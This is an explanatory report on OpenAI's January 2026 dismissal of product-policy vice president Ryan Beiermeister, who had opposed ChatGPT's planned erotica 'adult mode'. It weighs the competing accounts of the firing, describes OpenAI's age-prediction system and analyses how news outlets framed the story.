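# The firing of OpenAI's Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 and the competing accounts of why

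## ChatGPT's planned adult mode and Beiermeister's job at OpenAI, to December 2025

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. The company reportedly told her that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT. It is unclear whether her opposition played any part in her dismissal, and OpenAI denies that it did. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in February 2026. This report takes details of the Journal's article from other outlets' coverage, including Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

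### From a ban to an adult mode

Erotic use of OpenAI's language models caused trouble before ChatGPT existed, when the company was already selling access to them. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, described the problem in a New York Times essay, syndicated in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. A prominent customer ran a text role-playing game in which players and the AI made up stories together. Many of the stories turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions, and the AI sometimes led the story there. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd.

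After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses. According to Adler, the company worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, thought volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and had no tools for managing the risk. Adler's account implies that OpenAI did not object to erotica itself and that the ban would last only until those tools existed.

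The first public hint of a change came in May 2024, when OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document of rules for how its models should behave. The rules still barred most sexually explicit material, but the company wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer "NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts". NSFW ("not safe for work") content covered erotica, extreme gore and profanity. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that deepfakes were "out of the question, period" and that OpenAI was not setting out to make AI porn. According to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica* (2024), Jang said that whether users might one day make pornographic images with its tools depended on the definition of porn.

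One example in the Model Spec shows roughly how far the rules then moved. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex in a train. In the 2024 version, the model refuses outright. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 27, instead recommends a story that stays "non-graphic but still steamy".

A revision in February 2025 came between the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* covered its plans to allow some adult content, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, describes it as permitting written erotica in appropriate contexts. That permission was narrow. Under the October text, the model was still not supposed to generate erotica outside scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar settings. But the text applied the word "prohibited" only to sexual content involving minors. It classed erotica as "sensitive"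 and noted that OpenAI was looking for ways to let users generate it. When OpenAI announced adult mode, it had been saying publicly for 17 months that it might do something similar.

### Altman's case for it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had explained the reasoning a month before the announcement. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company and Altman, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT. On September 16, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the principles of user privacy, user freedom, and protecting teenagers were in conflict.

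He said people should be able to use the tools as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". ChatGPT should not flirt by default, but it should if an adult asks. It should not explain by default how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. OpenAI's internal phrase for this approach was "Treat our adult users like adults". For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. He accepted that OpenAI might have to ask some adults for identification, and called that a privacy compromise worth making.

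On October 14, Altman applied the principle to erotica in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the company had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could relax the restrictions in most cases. He said verified adults would get erotica in December.

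The reaction was strong enough that Altman posted again the next day. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to society's treatment of R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He also listed limits, which Futurism quotes more fully. OpenAI would still not allow things that harm others, and it would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. He added that erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom, and that the point had drawn more attention than he expected.

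Altman's argument combined a principle about adult freedom with two factual claims, that OpenAI had brought the mental health risks under control and that it could tell adults from children. Adler and Mark Cuban, the investor and television personality, questioned the claims but not the principle. Adler wrote that Altman had offered little evidence for the first. OpenAI did publish figures that month on signs of psychosis and suicidal thoughts among its users, but it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether things had improved. Cuban doubted the second claim ("I don't see how OpenAI can age gate successfully enough") and predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT altogether.

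OpenAI also had commercial reasons to allow erotica. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen strong demand from its users. Elon Musk's company xAI was already offering a sexualized anime companion in its Grok chatbot. In an August podcast, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" into ChatGPT, and he counted such features among the short-term moves that would increase growth at the expense of the company's long-term goal. Text erotica for adults who ask for it is a different product from an avatar, so the plan can be consistent with his remark, though the remark was awkward coming just two months before the announcement.

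### What the mode would have contained, and when

When OpenAI announced the plan, it did not say whether the erotica would be text, photographs or video, as Gizmodo pointed out in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* later reported that users would be able to have lewd text conversations with ChatGPT but not generate explicit images, audio or video. A company spokesperson described the planned content as smut rather than pornography. In its Model Spec, OpenAI banned sexual content involving minors without exception and promised a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn even if it allowed erotica.

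OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December 2025. That month Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026, and a January report carried by LexisNexis gave the same date. The company wanted to improve its age prediction first, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT adult mode in early 2026*, which cites The Verge. When Beiermeister lost her job in early January, the feature she had argued against was still officially due within three months. OpenAI shelved it in March 2026 without releasing it.

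### How age prediction was meant to keep minors out

Age prediction is OpenAI's system for estimating whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI announced it on September 16, 2025, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), and reported an early rollout on December 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The general rollout followed on January 20, 2026, with *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which gives the fullest early description of the system.

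1. A user who gives an age under 18 at sign-up gets the restricted teen version automatically.
2. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the holder is likely to be a minor. It looks at how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. A help page current in late November 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that the person talks about.
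3. If the model's estimate is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the teen version. It does the same where the system has too little information or too little confidence to decide.
4. The teen version reduces exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content promoting extreme dieting and, most relevant here, sexual or romantic role play.

The estimate can change over time, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. They keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, handles the verification and asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both, depending on the country. With an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the face with the selfie. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms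 that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen limits and stops running age prediction on the account.

So an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can correct the error by verifying their age, though this is annoying and means giving up some privacy. It is harder to catch a 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult with high confidence. The teenager has no reason to complain, and according to the late 2026 help page, the option to verify does not appear for accounts that ChatGPT already identifies as adult. The default to the teen version does not help either, because it applies only when the system's estimate is uncertain.

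Under OpenAI's September plan, adults would be offered ways to prove their age only where the company was not confident about it, although Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults" suggested that everyone would have to show proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also describes an approach that relied on prediction rather than hard identity checks, with an error rate that later counted against the whole project. The safety of adult mode for minors therefore depended largely on the accuracy of the age predictions, and in December 2025 OpenAI itself thought they needed improvement.

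### The well-being council

On October 14, the same day as Altman's first post, OpenAI introduced a group of outside advisers (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). Its eight members came from psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. Several had studied how technology affects children. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for instance on which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert sent to parents when a teenager seems to be in distress.

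The council's job was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but it had no veto. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", OpenAI wrote, and its earlier post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had made the same point. OpenAI did not mention erotica when it introduced the council, though the members later warned against adult mode.

### Beiermeister's job and career

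OpenAI's product policy team writes the rules for how people may use the company's products and helps design their enforcement. It also implements, enforces and communicates the policies for ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services, according to *Product Policy*, an OpenAI job advertisement for a manager of child-safety policy. That manager would maintain the child-safety rules for how OpenAI designs, launches and operates its products, and would turn them into standards that engineers can build in. Another advertisement, *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*, describes a manager who would evaluate product launches for possible misuse and give guidance on launch decisions.

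Adult mode fell within this remit. OpenAI had to decide which sexual content would stay forbidden, how to detect and handle violations, and what safeguards for minors had to be in place before launch. As the vice president in charge of product policy, Beiermeister would be expected to give her view on these questions. Raising objections was part of her job, so her opposition need not be read as rebellion. The job advertisements describe product policy staff as advisers who work alongside product, legal and safety teams, and do not suggest that they could stop a launch on their own.

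Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, a speaker profile from the Helsinki start-up conference, credits her with fourteen years of building products. Before joining OpenAI, she was a vice president at the data-analysis company Palantir, where she led development of Gotham, an analysis platform used by military, intelligence and civil agencies. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, she was a product director whose teams worked on election integrity, public health and youth safety, the last of which is close to the problem that adult mode posed. She studied political science at Northwestern University, where she was a champion debater.

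Beiermeister's title at OpenAI was vice president of product policy, but Gizmodo called her a "Safety VP" in its headline, and *Ryan Beiermeister*, her profile at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that later hired her, describes her as "leading AI safety work". Both labels have some basis, since rules against misuse and protections for children are safety work in the ordinary sense, and the Slush profile says she led policies and enforcement systems for "responsible AI use & safety". But they could also suggest that she ran OpenAI's separate Safety Systems team, or research into the dangers of advanced AI. The Safety Systems team includes the people who set standards for how the models behave on subjects such as mental health and teen safety, according to OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*. Beiermeister's title suggests a job closer to the product and to the people deciding when to ship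 it.

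## The January 2026 firing and what each side has said

Almost every public detail of the firing comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story published on February 10, 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister. She and the company each gave the paper a short statement, but neither described what had happened.

### The reported sequence

Beiermeister started a mentoring program for women at OpenAI in early 2025. The Journal learned about it from people familiar with the matter, according to Landymore's Futurism article, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The program "connected women from different parts of the company", who met in small groups to discuss career strategies.

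Gizmodo reports, citing the Journal's anonymous sources, that Beiermeister told colleagues before she was fired that she opposed adult mode. It is unclear whether those colleagues included Altman, or whether she ever objected in writing. *OpenAI Fires Executive Who Warned About 'Adult Mode'* (2026), from the conservative news site Townhall, adds that she warned about the plan "repeatedly", a detail that Landymore and Gizmodo do not mention.

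The Journal's anonymous sources also said that Beiermeister thought OpenAI's protections against child-exploitation content were too weak and questioned whether the company could keep adult material away from teenagers. Age prediction could help with the teenagers, but it does nothing about a verified adult who asks for a sexual story about a child. Allowing some erotica is harder than refusing all of it because the model has to judge the characters' ages as well as recognize sexual content, even when a user leaves the ages vague or changes them halfway through. OpenAI had already run into this problem in 2021, when some of the role-playing stories that Adler described involved children.

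Beiermeister's worry about teenagers was close to OpenAI's official position, since management was holding adult mode back until age prediction improved. The company announced the general rollout of age prediction only after she had gone. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), a digest of the Journal's story, also mentions resistance from some staff and from members of the well-being council. Beiermeister seems to have opposed the launch itself, while management wanted only to postpone it.

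It is unclear when Beiermeister first objected. The Decoder reports that Altman announced adult mode in October without notifying employees beforehand, which caused frustration inside the company. If she also had no notice, she could have opposed the announced plan only from October 14, about twelve weeks before she lost her job. But OpenAI had been publicly considering erotica since May 2024, and as head of product policy, she could easily have argued against the idea long before Altman's post.

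Beiermeister was on a leave of absence shortly before OpenAI fired her. The outlets don't give the dates or reason for the leave, or make clear whether she asked for it or OpenAI imposed it. Landymore and TechSpot, a technology news site, write only that the firing followed the leave, while Townhall reports that OpenAI fired her shortly after she returned to work.

OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January, telling her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Newser attributes the firing, its date and the stated reason to the Journal's anonymous sources. Neither side appears to have disputed these details, although OpenAI used the milder word "departure" in its statement. Beiermeister's profiles at Slush and Founders Fund list the OpenAI job without mentioning how it ended.

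### The discrimination complaint

Sex discrimination at work means treating someone worse because of their sex, for example in pay, promotion, assignments or discipline. It doesn't have to involve sexual behavior. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, wrote in its opening sentence that a colleague had accused Beiermeister of "sexual harassment", but a few lines later gave the reason for the firing as sexual discrimination. Harassment can be a form of sex discrimination, but Gizmodo, Newser and Landymore do not report an accusation of harassment, so Babel's opening is probably a mistake.

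The outlets also differ on who complained. TechSpot and Townhall write that a male colleague accused her. Gizmodo and Newser report only that the alleged discrimination was against a male colleague, so someone else could have raised the matter on his behalf. "Complaint" here means whatever brought the allegation to OpenAI's attention, which may have been a formal document or a conversation with a manager.

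Landymore calls the women's mentoring program "a pertinent detail" in light of the allegation and invites readers to read between the lines. But the outlets do not report that the complaint concerned the program, or that anyone at OpenAI had objected to it, and it had been running for most of a year when the company fired her. The program is almost no evidence about her conduct either way, because many people who treat men fairly run mentoring programs for women, and running one does not stop a person from discriminating.

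### What the two statements cover

Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Her denial extends beyond the one colleague but concerns only her own conduct. She did not deny that someone had complained, accuse the colleague of lying, or offer her own explanation for the firing.

In her denial, Beiermeister did not allege that she was fired in retaliation for raising a concern. Gizmodo, Landymore, Newser, TechSpot and CNN all quote the denial, and none quotes her as linking the firing to adult mode. She does not appear to have made that claim publicly since. The suggestion of retaliation comes from the order of events and how journalists and commentators have presented it.

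Some dismissed employees do publicly accuse their employer of retaliation. In October 2026, three former OpenAI researchers disputed the company's reason for firing them and alleged that it had dismissed them after they raised concerns about AI, according to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). Still, Beiermeister's silence is weak evidence that she saw no retaliation. People who leave companies may say little for many reasons, including legal advice, a settlement or a new job they would rather talk about. It is not known whether any applied to her.

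In the fullest version of its statement, which Gizmodo quotes, OpenAI said that Beiermeister "made valuable contributions during her time at OpenAI" and that her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...". The statement did not mention discrimination, a complaint or an investigation, or otherwise indicate that the company had accused her of anything.

OpenAI also did not mention adult mode by name in its denial. TechSpot paraphrases the company as saying that the firing had nothing to do with her views on adult mode or any other issue. That is a fair inference, because "any issue she raised" would naturally include adult mode, but it is more specific than OpenAI's statement. The company's phrase "not related to" rules out even a minor role for her objections. If OpenAI had said only that it did not fire her "because of" them, they could still have mattered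 a little.

However, "any issue she raised" covers only issues she brought up. OpenAI did not say that the firing was unrelated to her leave, the mentoring program or her relationships with other executives. There is no evidence that any of these played a part, and a company can hardly rule out every possible reason in a two-line statement to a newspaper.

In June 2026, the Journal published an article about a game show in which Beiermeister appeared, and the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried it. According to the article, OpenAI said it had based the dismissal on allegations of sexual discrimination. This may refer to a public confirmation, or it may be a shortened version of the February story, in which OpenAI reportedly gave Beiermeister that reason in private. It is hard to tell which, because the article does not quote the company and its exact words do not appear to be public.

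OpenAI has been more forthcoming about other firings. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company dismissed the three researchers in the autumn, it told the Journal that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Publicly accusing Beiermeister of discrimination, however, would draw attention to the male colleague as well as to her, and would invite a defamation suit if the accusation turned out to be wrong. These risks could explain why OpenAI has said less about her firing, whether or not the accusation was true.

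### How both statements could be true

The two denials that news stories set side by side could both be accurate. Beiermeister denies that she discriminated, and OpenAI denies that her objections led to the firing. Suppose a colleague sincerely believed that she had treated him unfairly because he was a man, and OpenAI looked into it, believed him and fired her. Her denial would be accurate if he was wrong about her motive, and OpenAI's would be accurate if her views on erotica did not influence anyone who made the decision.

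This kind of mistake is easy to make, because discrimination depends on motive. For example, a manager might give a project to a woman when a man on the team also wanted it. That is discrimination if the manager passed him over because he is a man, but an ordinary decision if the manager thought she would do it better. The manager and the man can agree on everything that happened and still disagree, in good faith, about whether it was discrimination.

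Proving whether Beiermeister discriminated would not settle why OpenAI fired her. OpenAI could have treated her more harshly because she opposed adult mode even if documents showed that she had discriminated, and it could have made an honest error if they showed that she had not.

### Four explanations

There are at least four ways to explain the firing. They differ in what they imply about the two denials.

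| Explanation | Beiermeister's denial | OpenAI's denial |
|---|---|---|
| A well-founded complaint alone led to the firing | False | True |
| OpenAI acted in good faith on a mistaken complaint | True | True |
| Mixed motive | True or false | False if the second motive was an issue she raised |
| Pretext | Probably true | False if the hidden reason was an issue she raised |

If the complaint was well founded and was the only reason OpenAI fired her, the company's files should contain a specific account of what she did, some evidence beyond one person's word, and a record of her reply. OpenAI should also have treated similar conduct by other executives about as severely, including executives who supported adult mode.

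A good-faith mistake would also involve a complaint, some kind of inquiry and a decision that did not mention erotica. But the evidence would be weaker. An independent reviewer might find that it showed a disagreement or a clumsy decision, from which OpenAI had wrongly inferred bias. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell these first two explanations apart, because the company's behavior would look the same in both.

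A mixed-motive firing has both a legitimate and an illegitimate reason. Managers might have believed the complaint and also been glad to get rid of a critic. If so, one would expect a genuine complaint and signs that Beiermeister's opposition to adult mode affected the outcome, such as messages that discuss both or a harsher penalty than others received for similar behavior. If OpenAI would have only warned a vice president who supported adult mode and faced the same complaint, Beiermeister probably lost her job because of her objections, even if the complaint was real.

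In this version, the stated reason was a pretext, and managers decided to remove her before they found grounds for it. The complaint might have surfaced only after she objected, or managers might have revived an old one they had ignored. The inquiry might have been brief, or have started after the decision was made. The company might also have changed its explanation over time.

Managers can use a sincere and even accurate complaint as a pretext if they would otherwise have let it pass. This is why the table lists Beiermeister's denial as only "probably" true. The hidden reason could also be something other than adult mode, such as a rivalry or a reorganization. In that case, OpenAI would have misled her about the reason, but its statement to the Journal would still be literally true.

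### How far the public facts help

The public facts are compatible with all four explanations. The main evidence for retaliation is that Beiermeister opposed adult mode and then lost her job. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Raising objections was part of her job as head of product policy, so she would probably have objected to something recently whenever OpenAI fired her, whatever the reason.

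Suppose, for illustration, that a reader put the chance of retaliation at 10% before learning of her objections, and that a person in her job has an 80% chance of having recently opposed some major plan. A retaliatory firing always follows an objection, and a firing for other reasons follows one 80% of the time. Learning that she had objected then multiplies the odds of retaliation by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises the probability from 10% to about 12%.

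A fair objection is that adult mode mattered more than most plans. Altman had announced it personally, and The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that he had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. Opposing a project like that is rarer and might annoy more powerful people. If only 30% of people in her position would have done so, the multiplier is about 3.3 and the probability of retaliation rises to 27%, which is a substantial increase but still less likely than not. Someone who starts with a more negative view of how technology companies treat internal critics will get a higher figure.

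Other facts point weakly in the opposite direction. OpenAI shared her concern about keeping minors out, at least officially, and had delayed the launch partly because of it, so it had less reason to see her as an opponent on that issue. A shifting explanation would have been a warning sign, but the stated reason seems to have stayed the same between January, when OpenAI reportedly gave it to her, and June, when the Journal repeated it.

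The other critics of adult mode could provide a better test. If OpenAI kept employees who had raised similar objections, it would seem less likely that objecting was enough to get someone fired. But the outlets do not name those employees or report what happened to them. The comparison would also be imperfect, because a vice president can obstruct a launch more than a junior employee can. Members of the well-being council are an even weaker comparison, since they were outside advisers with no jobs at OpenAI to lose.

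The two denials are little help in choosing among the four explanations. OpenAI would have wanted to deny a link between the firing and her objections under any of them. Beiermeister's denial is perhaps slightly more informative, because someone who knew that damaging documents existed might have preferred not to comment. But people who have discriminated often do not think they have, and can deny it as firmly as people who have not.

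### What is not public

The missing facts are mostly ones that OpenAI, Beiermeister or the colleague could supply:

- What she allegedly did, and when. Without this, outsiders cannot judge whether the conduct was discriminatory or whether firing her was a proportionate response.
- Who complained, and in what form. A written complaint with a date on it would be much more informative than a later recollection.
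- Whether OpenAI investigated. If it did, it would matter who ran the inquiry, whether they heard her side and what they concluded.
- Who decided to fire her, and what they knew. A manager who had never heard about her objections could not have been punishing her for them, unless someone who had heard about them was steering the decision.
- Why she was on leave. If OpenAI put her on leave while it looked into the complaint, this would be a sign that it had a process. If she took leave for reasons of her own, it would reveal nothing about the complaint.
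- How OpenAI treated similar complaints about other senior staff.

Whether the complaint or her objections came first is also unknown, and this may be the most useful missing fact. If the complaint came first, her later objections cannot have prompted it, although they could still have affected the penalty. If she objected first, retaliation is possible, but so is coincidence, because her job often required her to object. Babel's opening sentence places the accusation shortly before her criticism of adult mode, but it also changes the accusation from discrimination to harassment, and Gizmodo, Landymore, Newser and TechSpot do not give this order, so it is not a reliable guide.

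## How news outlets told the story in February 2026

News sites in the United States, India and Ukraine soon retold the Wall Street Journal's story of February 10, 2026. They mostly agreed on the basic facts, which they all got from the Journal. They differed more in which facts they put first and in how strongly they hinted that OpenAI had punished a critic.

### One exclusive behind many articles

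According to the retellings, the Journal's unnamed sources described the firing, the reason OpenAI gave Beiermeister, her objections to adult mode and the mentoring program. The Journal also reported wider opposition to adult mode. Employees who assess how chatbots affect people's well-being took part in the internal discussions, according to *OpenAI fires one of its top managers*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Saha writes in *OpenAI Fires Policy Executive Ryan Beiermeister for Opposing ChatGPT Adult Mode* that many researchers at OpenAI warned that sexual content could strengthen unhealthy attachments to ChatGPT. The Journal's article covered the dispute over adult mode as well as the dismissal, which helps explain why the outlets that followed it mentioned both.

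The Journal's exclusive seems solid on the basic facts. The paper asked both OpenAI and Beiermeister for comment, and both had good reason to correct a wrong date or a wrong account of what OpenAI told her. The exclusive is weaker on why she was fired. The retellings do not mention how many sources the Journal had, what jobs they held or whether any of them had seen the complaint. A colleague who had heard Beiermeister criticize adult mode could reliably describe her opinions but might know nothing about the allegation against her.

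Sources also choose what to tell a reporter. Someone who thought OpenAI had treated Beiermeister badly would probably bring up adult mode, and someone who wanted to defend the company would probably bring up the discrimination complaint. Either could be telling the truth, but the idea that the two facts belong together may have come from the sources' opinions rather than anything they had seen.

The later articles all rely on the Journal's reporting, so they are not independent evidence about the firing. Landymore, Saha and Newser each place it in early January, but if the Journal's sources had the month wrong, all three are wrong too. Townhall credits "The Wall Street Journal and several other outlets", but the other outlets were repeating the Journal.

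Some outlets relied on other retellings of the story. AIChief's *OpenAI Axed Exec Over 'Adult Mode' Pushback* credits The Verge with the original report, and The American Bazaar drew on TechCrunch as well as the Journal. TechSpot seems to have relied on Gizmodo, or on a source that both used. The two articles describe the well-being council as a body within OpenAI, although its members are outside advisers, and quote an old assurance that there was "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". Gizmodo traces the quote to a comment OpenAI gave the news site Mashable in 2024, while TechSpot attributes it to Altman.

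### Headlines, labels and hedges

The comparison below of the main American outlets uses only the text of the TechSpot and CNN articles. For TechCrunch, it uses the headline and what The American Bazaar reports from the article.

| Outlet | Puts first | Calls Beiermeister | Main hedge | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch | Both facts | "policy exec" | "reportedly" | An OpenAI spokesperson on age prediction |
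| Gizmodo | The stated reason | "Safety VP" | "Reportedly" | OpenAI's 2024 comment on pornography |
| Newser | Her opposition | "senior safety leader" | "reportedly told" | A Reuters report on age prediction |
| TechSpot | Her opposition | "vice president of product policy" | "According to reports" | Firings at other companies |
| CNN | Her opposition | "one of its top safety executives" | Credits the Journal | Departures from other AI companies |
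| Landymore (Futurism) | Her opposition | "top safety exec" | "allegedly" | The politics of diversity programs |
| Townhall | Her warnings | "senior policy executive" | None in the headline | A study of Character.AI |

The additions contain no new reporting on the firing. CNN mentions that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but does so right after describing the closure of a different OpenAI team.

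Gizmodo wrote in its headline that OpenAI had "Reportedly Fired" Beiermeister "for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague". The word "reportedly" casts doubt on the firing, which neither side disputes, but leaves the discrimination looking like a fact. Someone who read only the headline would probably conclude that she had discriminated against him. Gizmodo quotes her denial in the article's second paragraph.

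TechCrunch avoided this problem by using the word "claim", which leaves open whether Beiermeister was guilty. Its headline was "OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's 'adult mode' reportedly fired on discrimination claim", according to the reference list in Maverick-jkp's *Ryan Beiermeister OpenAI Case*, a post on DEV Community, where programmers publish their own articles. Newser was the most careful, writing beneath its headline that Beiermeister "was reportedly told she was fired for sexual discrimination", which gives discrimination as OpenAI's stated reason without vouching for it.

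Saha wrote that OpenAI fired Beiermeister after "alleged internal disagreements" about adult mode. The disagreements are among the better-supported parts of the story, since the Journal reported objections from several groups of people. It is doubtful whether they caused the firing, but Saha didn't hedge that claim in the headline.

Four of the seven outlets in the table used the word "safety" to describe Beiermeister's job. The description is defensible, but it makes OpenAI seem to be removing someone who protects the public, an impression that "policy executive" doesn't give. The outlets that used it were not always the more suspicious ones. Townhall was among the most suspicious and called her a policy executive, while Newser was restrained and called her a safety leader.

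The outlets also differ on whether OpenAI has publicly accused Beiermeister of discrimination. The company statement that Gizmodo and others quote does not mention it. Gizmodo, Newser and Babel report the accusation as something OpenAI told her. Three others write as if OpenAI had made it in public. Landymore writes that OpenAI "maintains" that she allegedly discriminated, Saha that it "has explained" the reason, and dev.ua that "the company said" it had acted on a male colleague's complaint. These three may have seen some further comment from the company, but more likely they merged what it reportedly told her in private with what it told the newspaper.

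### How the word "after" suggests a cause

The coverage hinted at a cause largely through the word "after". Landymore wrote that OpenAI fired Beiermeister "after she opposed" the decision to allow sexual content, and CNN wrote that it fired her "after she voiced opposition". Both are right about the order of events, but people often take "after" to imply a cause, just as "she went home after spilling coffee on her shirt" suggests that she left because of the coffee.

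TechSpot also used "after" for the rival explanation, writing that the firing came "after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination". The American Bazaar used the word for both explanations, writing in its opening sentence that the firing came after the accusation and a few lines later that it came after her criticism of adult mode. Townhall did the same. These versions are fairer than those that use "after" only for adult mode, but readers could easily conclude that both were causes.

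Some outlets also made the events look closer together than they were. Newser wrote that OpenAI had parted ways with Beiermeister "just as it prepares to let ChatGPT get more explicit". LatestLY, an Indian news site, wrote in *OpenAI Fires Ryan Beiermeister, Vice President of Product Policy Amid Internal Dispute* that the firing coincided with internal debates about the feature. The firing was about five weeks old when these articles appeared. The debates had probably been going on for months, so a firing on almost any date that winter would have coincided with them.

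### Futurism's and Townhall's suspicions

Futurism and Townhall openly expressed suspicion about the firing. Futurism printed "This is shady" directly beneath its headline. Townhall reported OpenAI's denial but called the timing "still suspect" because the firing came "right after" Beiermeister had raised alarms about vulnerable users, especially children.

The other outlets give no date for her objections, so their accounts do not support Townhall's phrase "right after." She might have raised them days or many months before the firing. A short gap would be stronger evidence of a connection, so Townhall's argument depends on a date that it does not appear to have.

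Townhall also cited a 2025 investigation by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, to show that people like Beiermeister had reason to worry. Researchers used accounts registered to children on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. In 50 hours of testing, they recorded 669 harmful interactions and classed almost 300 as grooming. These figures support her concern about sexual chatbots and minors, but they don't help explain the firing, because an executive can be right about a product and still have mistreated a colleague.

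Landymore made a more political argument but left readers to draw the conclusion. After describing the mentoring program for women, Landymore noted that the Trump administration was pressing companies over diversity programs and alleged discrimination against white people, and that OpenAI and some of its top executives were "very cozy" with the administration.

The political climate may have made OpenAI more willing to act on a complaint from a man. A company that wanted the administration's goodwill might fear looking indifferent to discrimination against men, and might punish a senior woman more harshly than it would have a few years earlier. Landymore offers no evidence that this happened, and the article does not cover whether OpenAI had scaled back its other programs for women or changed how it handled such complaints.

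This theory also competes with the one in Futurism's headline. If OpenAI fired Beiermeister because it was nervous about the politics of discrimination, then the complaint was the reason, and her views on adult mode need not have mattered. OpenAI's statement that her departure was unrelated to any issue she raised would be true. Evidence for this theory would leave less need for Futurism's theory to explain the firing, though the two are easy to combine because both make the company look bad.

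Landymore then returned to adult mode by quoting the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who joked that tech executives could now "summarily fire anyone" who criticized their wish to have sex with robots. The joke is fair as satire, but Landymore wrote that Merchant "spells it out", which presents it as an explanation of the firing. It is a weak explanation, because the Journal reported that other employees also objected to adult mode, and the retellings do not mention OpenAI firing any of them. It is also unclear whether the firing was summary, since what OpenAI did before dismissing Beiermeister is not known.

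Townhall, a conservative site, somewhat surprisingly sided with Beiermeister, who had been accused of discriminating against a man. Futurism and Townhall presumably disagree about diversity programs, but both were suspicious of OpenAI, which suggests that the suspicion was not simply partisan. Both outlets were working from the same few facts, however, so their agreement does not make the suspicion better founded.

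TechSpot's article lent some support to both accounts. Its opening paragraph gave discrimination as the reason for the firing and repeated OpenAI's denial of any other reason, attributing both only to "reports". It later supplied a possible motive for firing a critic of adult mode, noting that the adult entertainment industry is worth close to $200 billion and that OpenAI expected to lose billions of dollars. Those figures better explain why OpenAI would launch adult mode than why it would fire a critic who probably could not have stopped the launch.

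TechSpot ended by writing that, "whatever the truth" about Beiermeister, companies had fired employees for speaking out before. Only two of its four examples fit well. An engineer at the game company Ubisoft had publicly criticized its return-to-office rule, and a Google worker had criticized unregulated AI. The other two examples were Coinbase engineers who refused to use a technology and X employees who did not accept Elon Musk's "hardcore" work schedule. Those people declined to work as instructed, and nobody has reported that Beiermeister did so.

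### Who used the word "retaliation"

Gizmodo, Landymore, TechSpot, CNN, Newser and Townhall do not use the word "retaliation", even where they hint at it. They had good reason to be cautious, because the word accuses a company of something that may be illegal, and Beiermeister had not made the accusation herself. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three researchers OpenAI fired later in 2026 did make that accusation, so reporters had more basis for using the word in their case.

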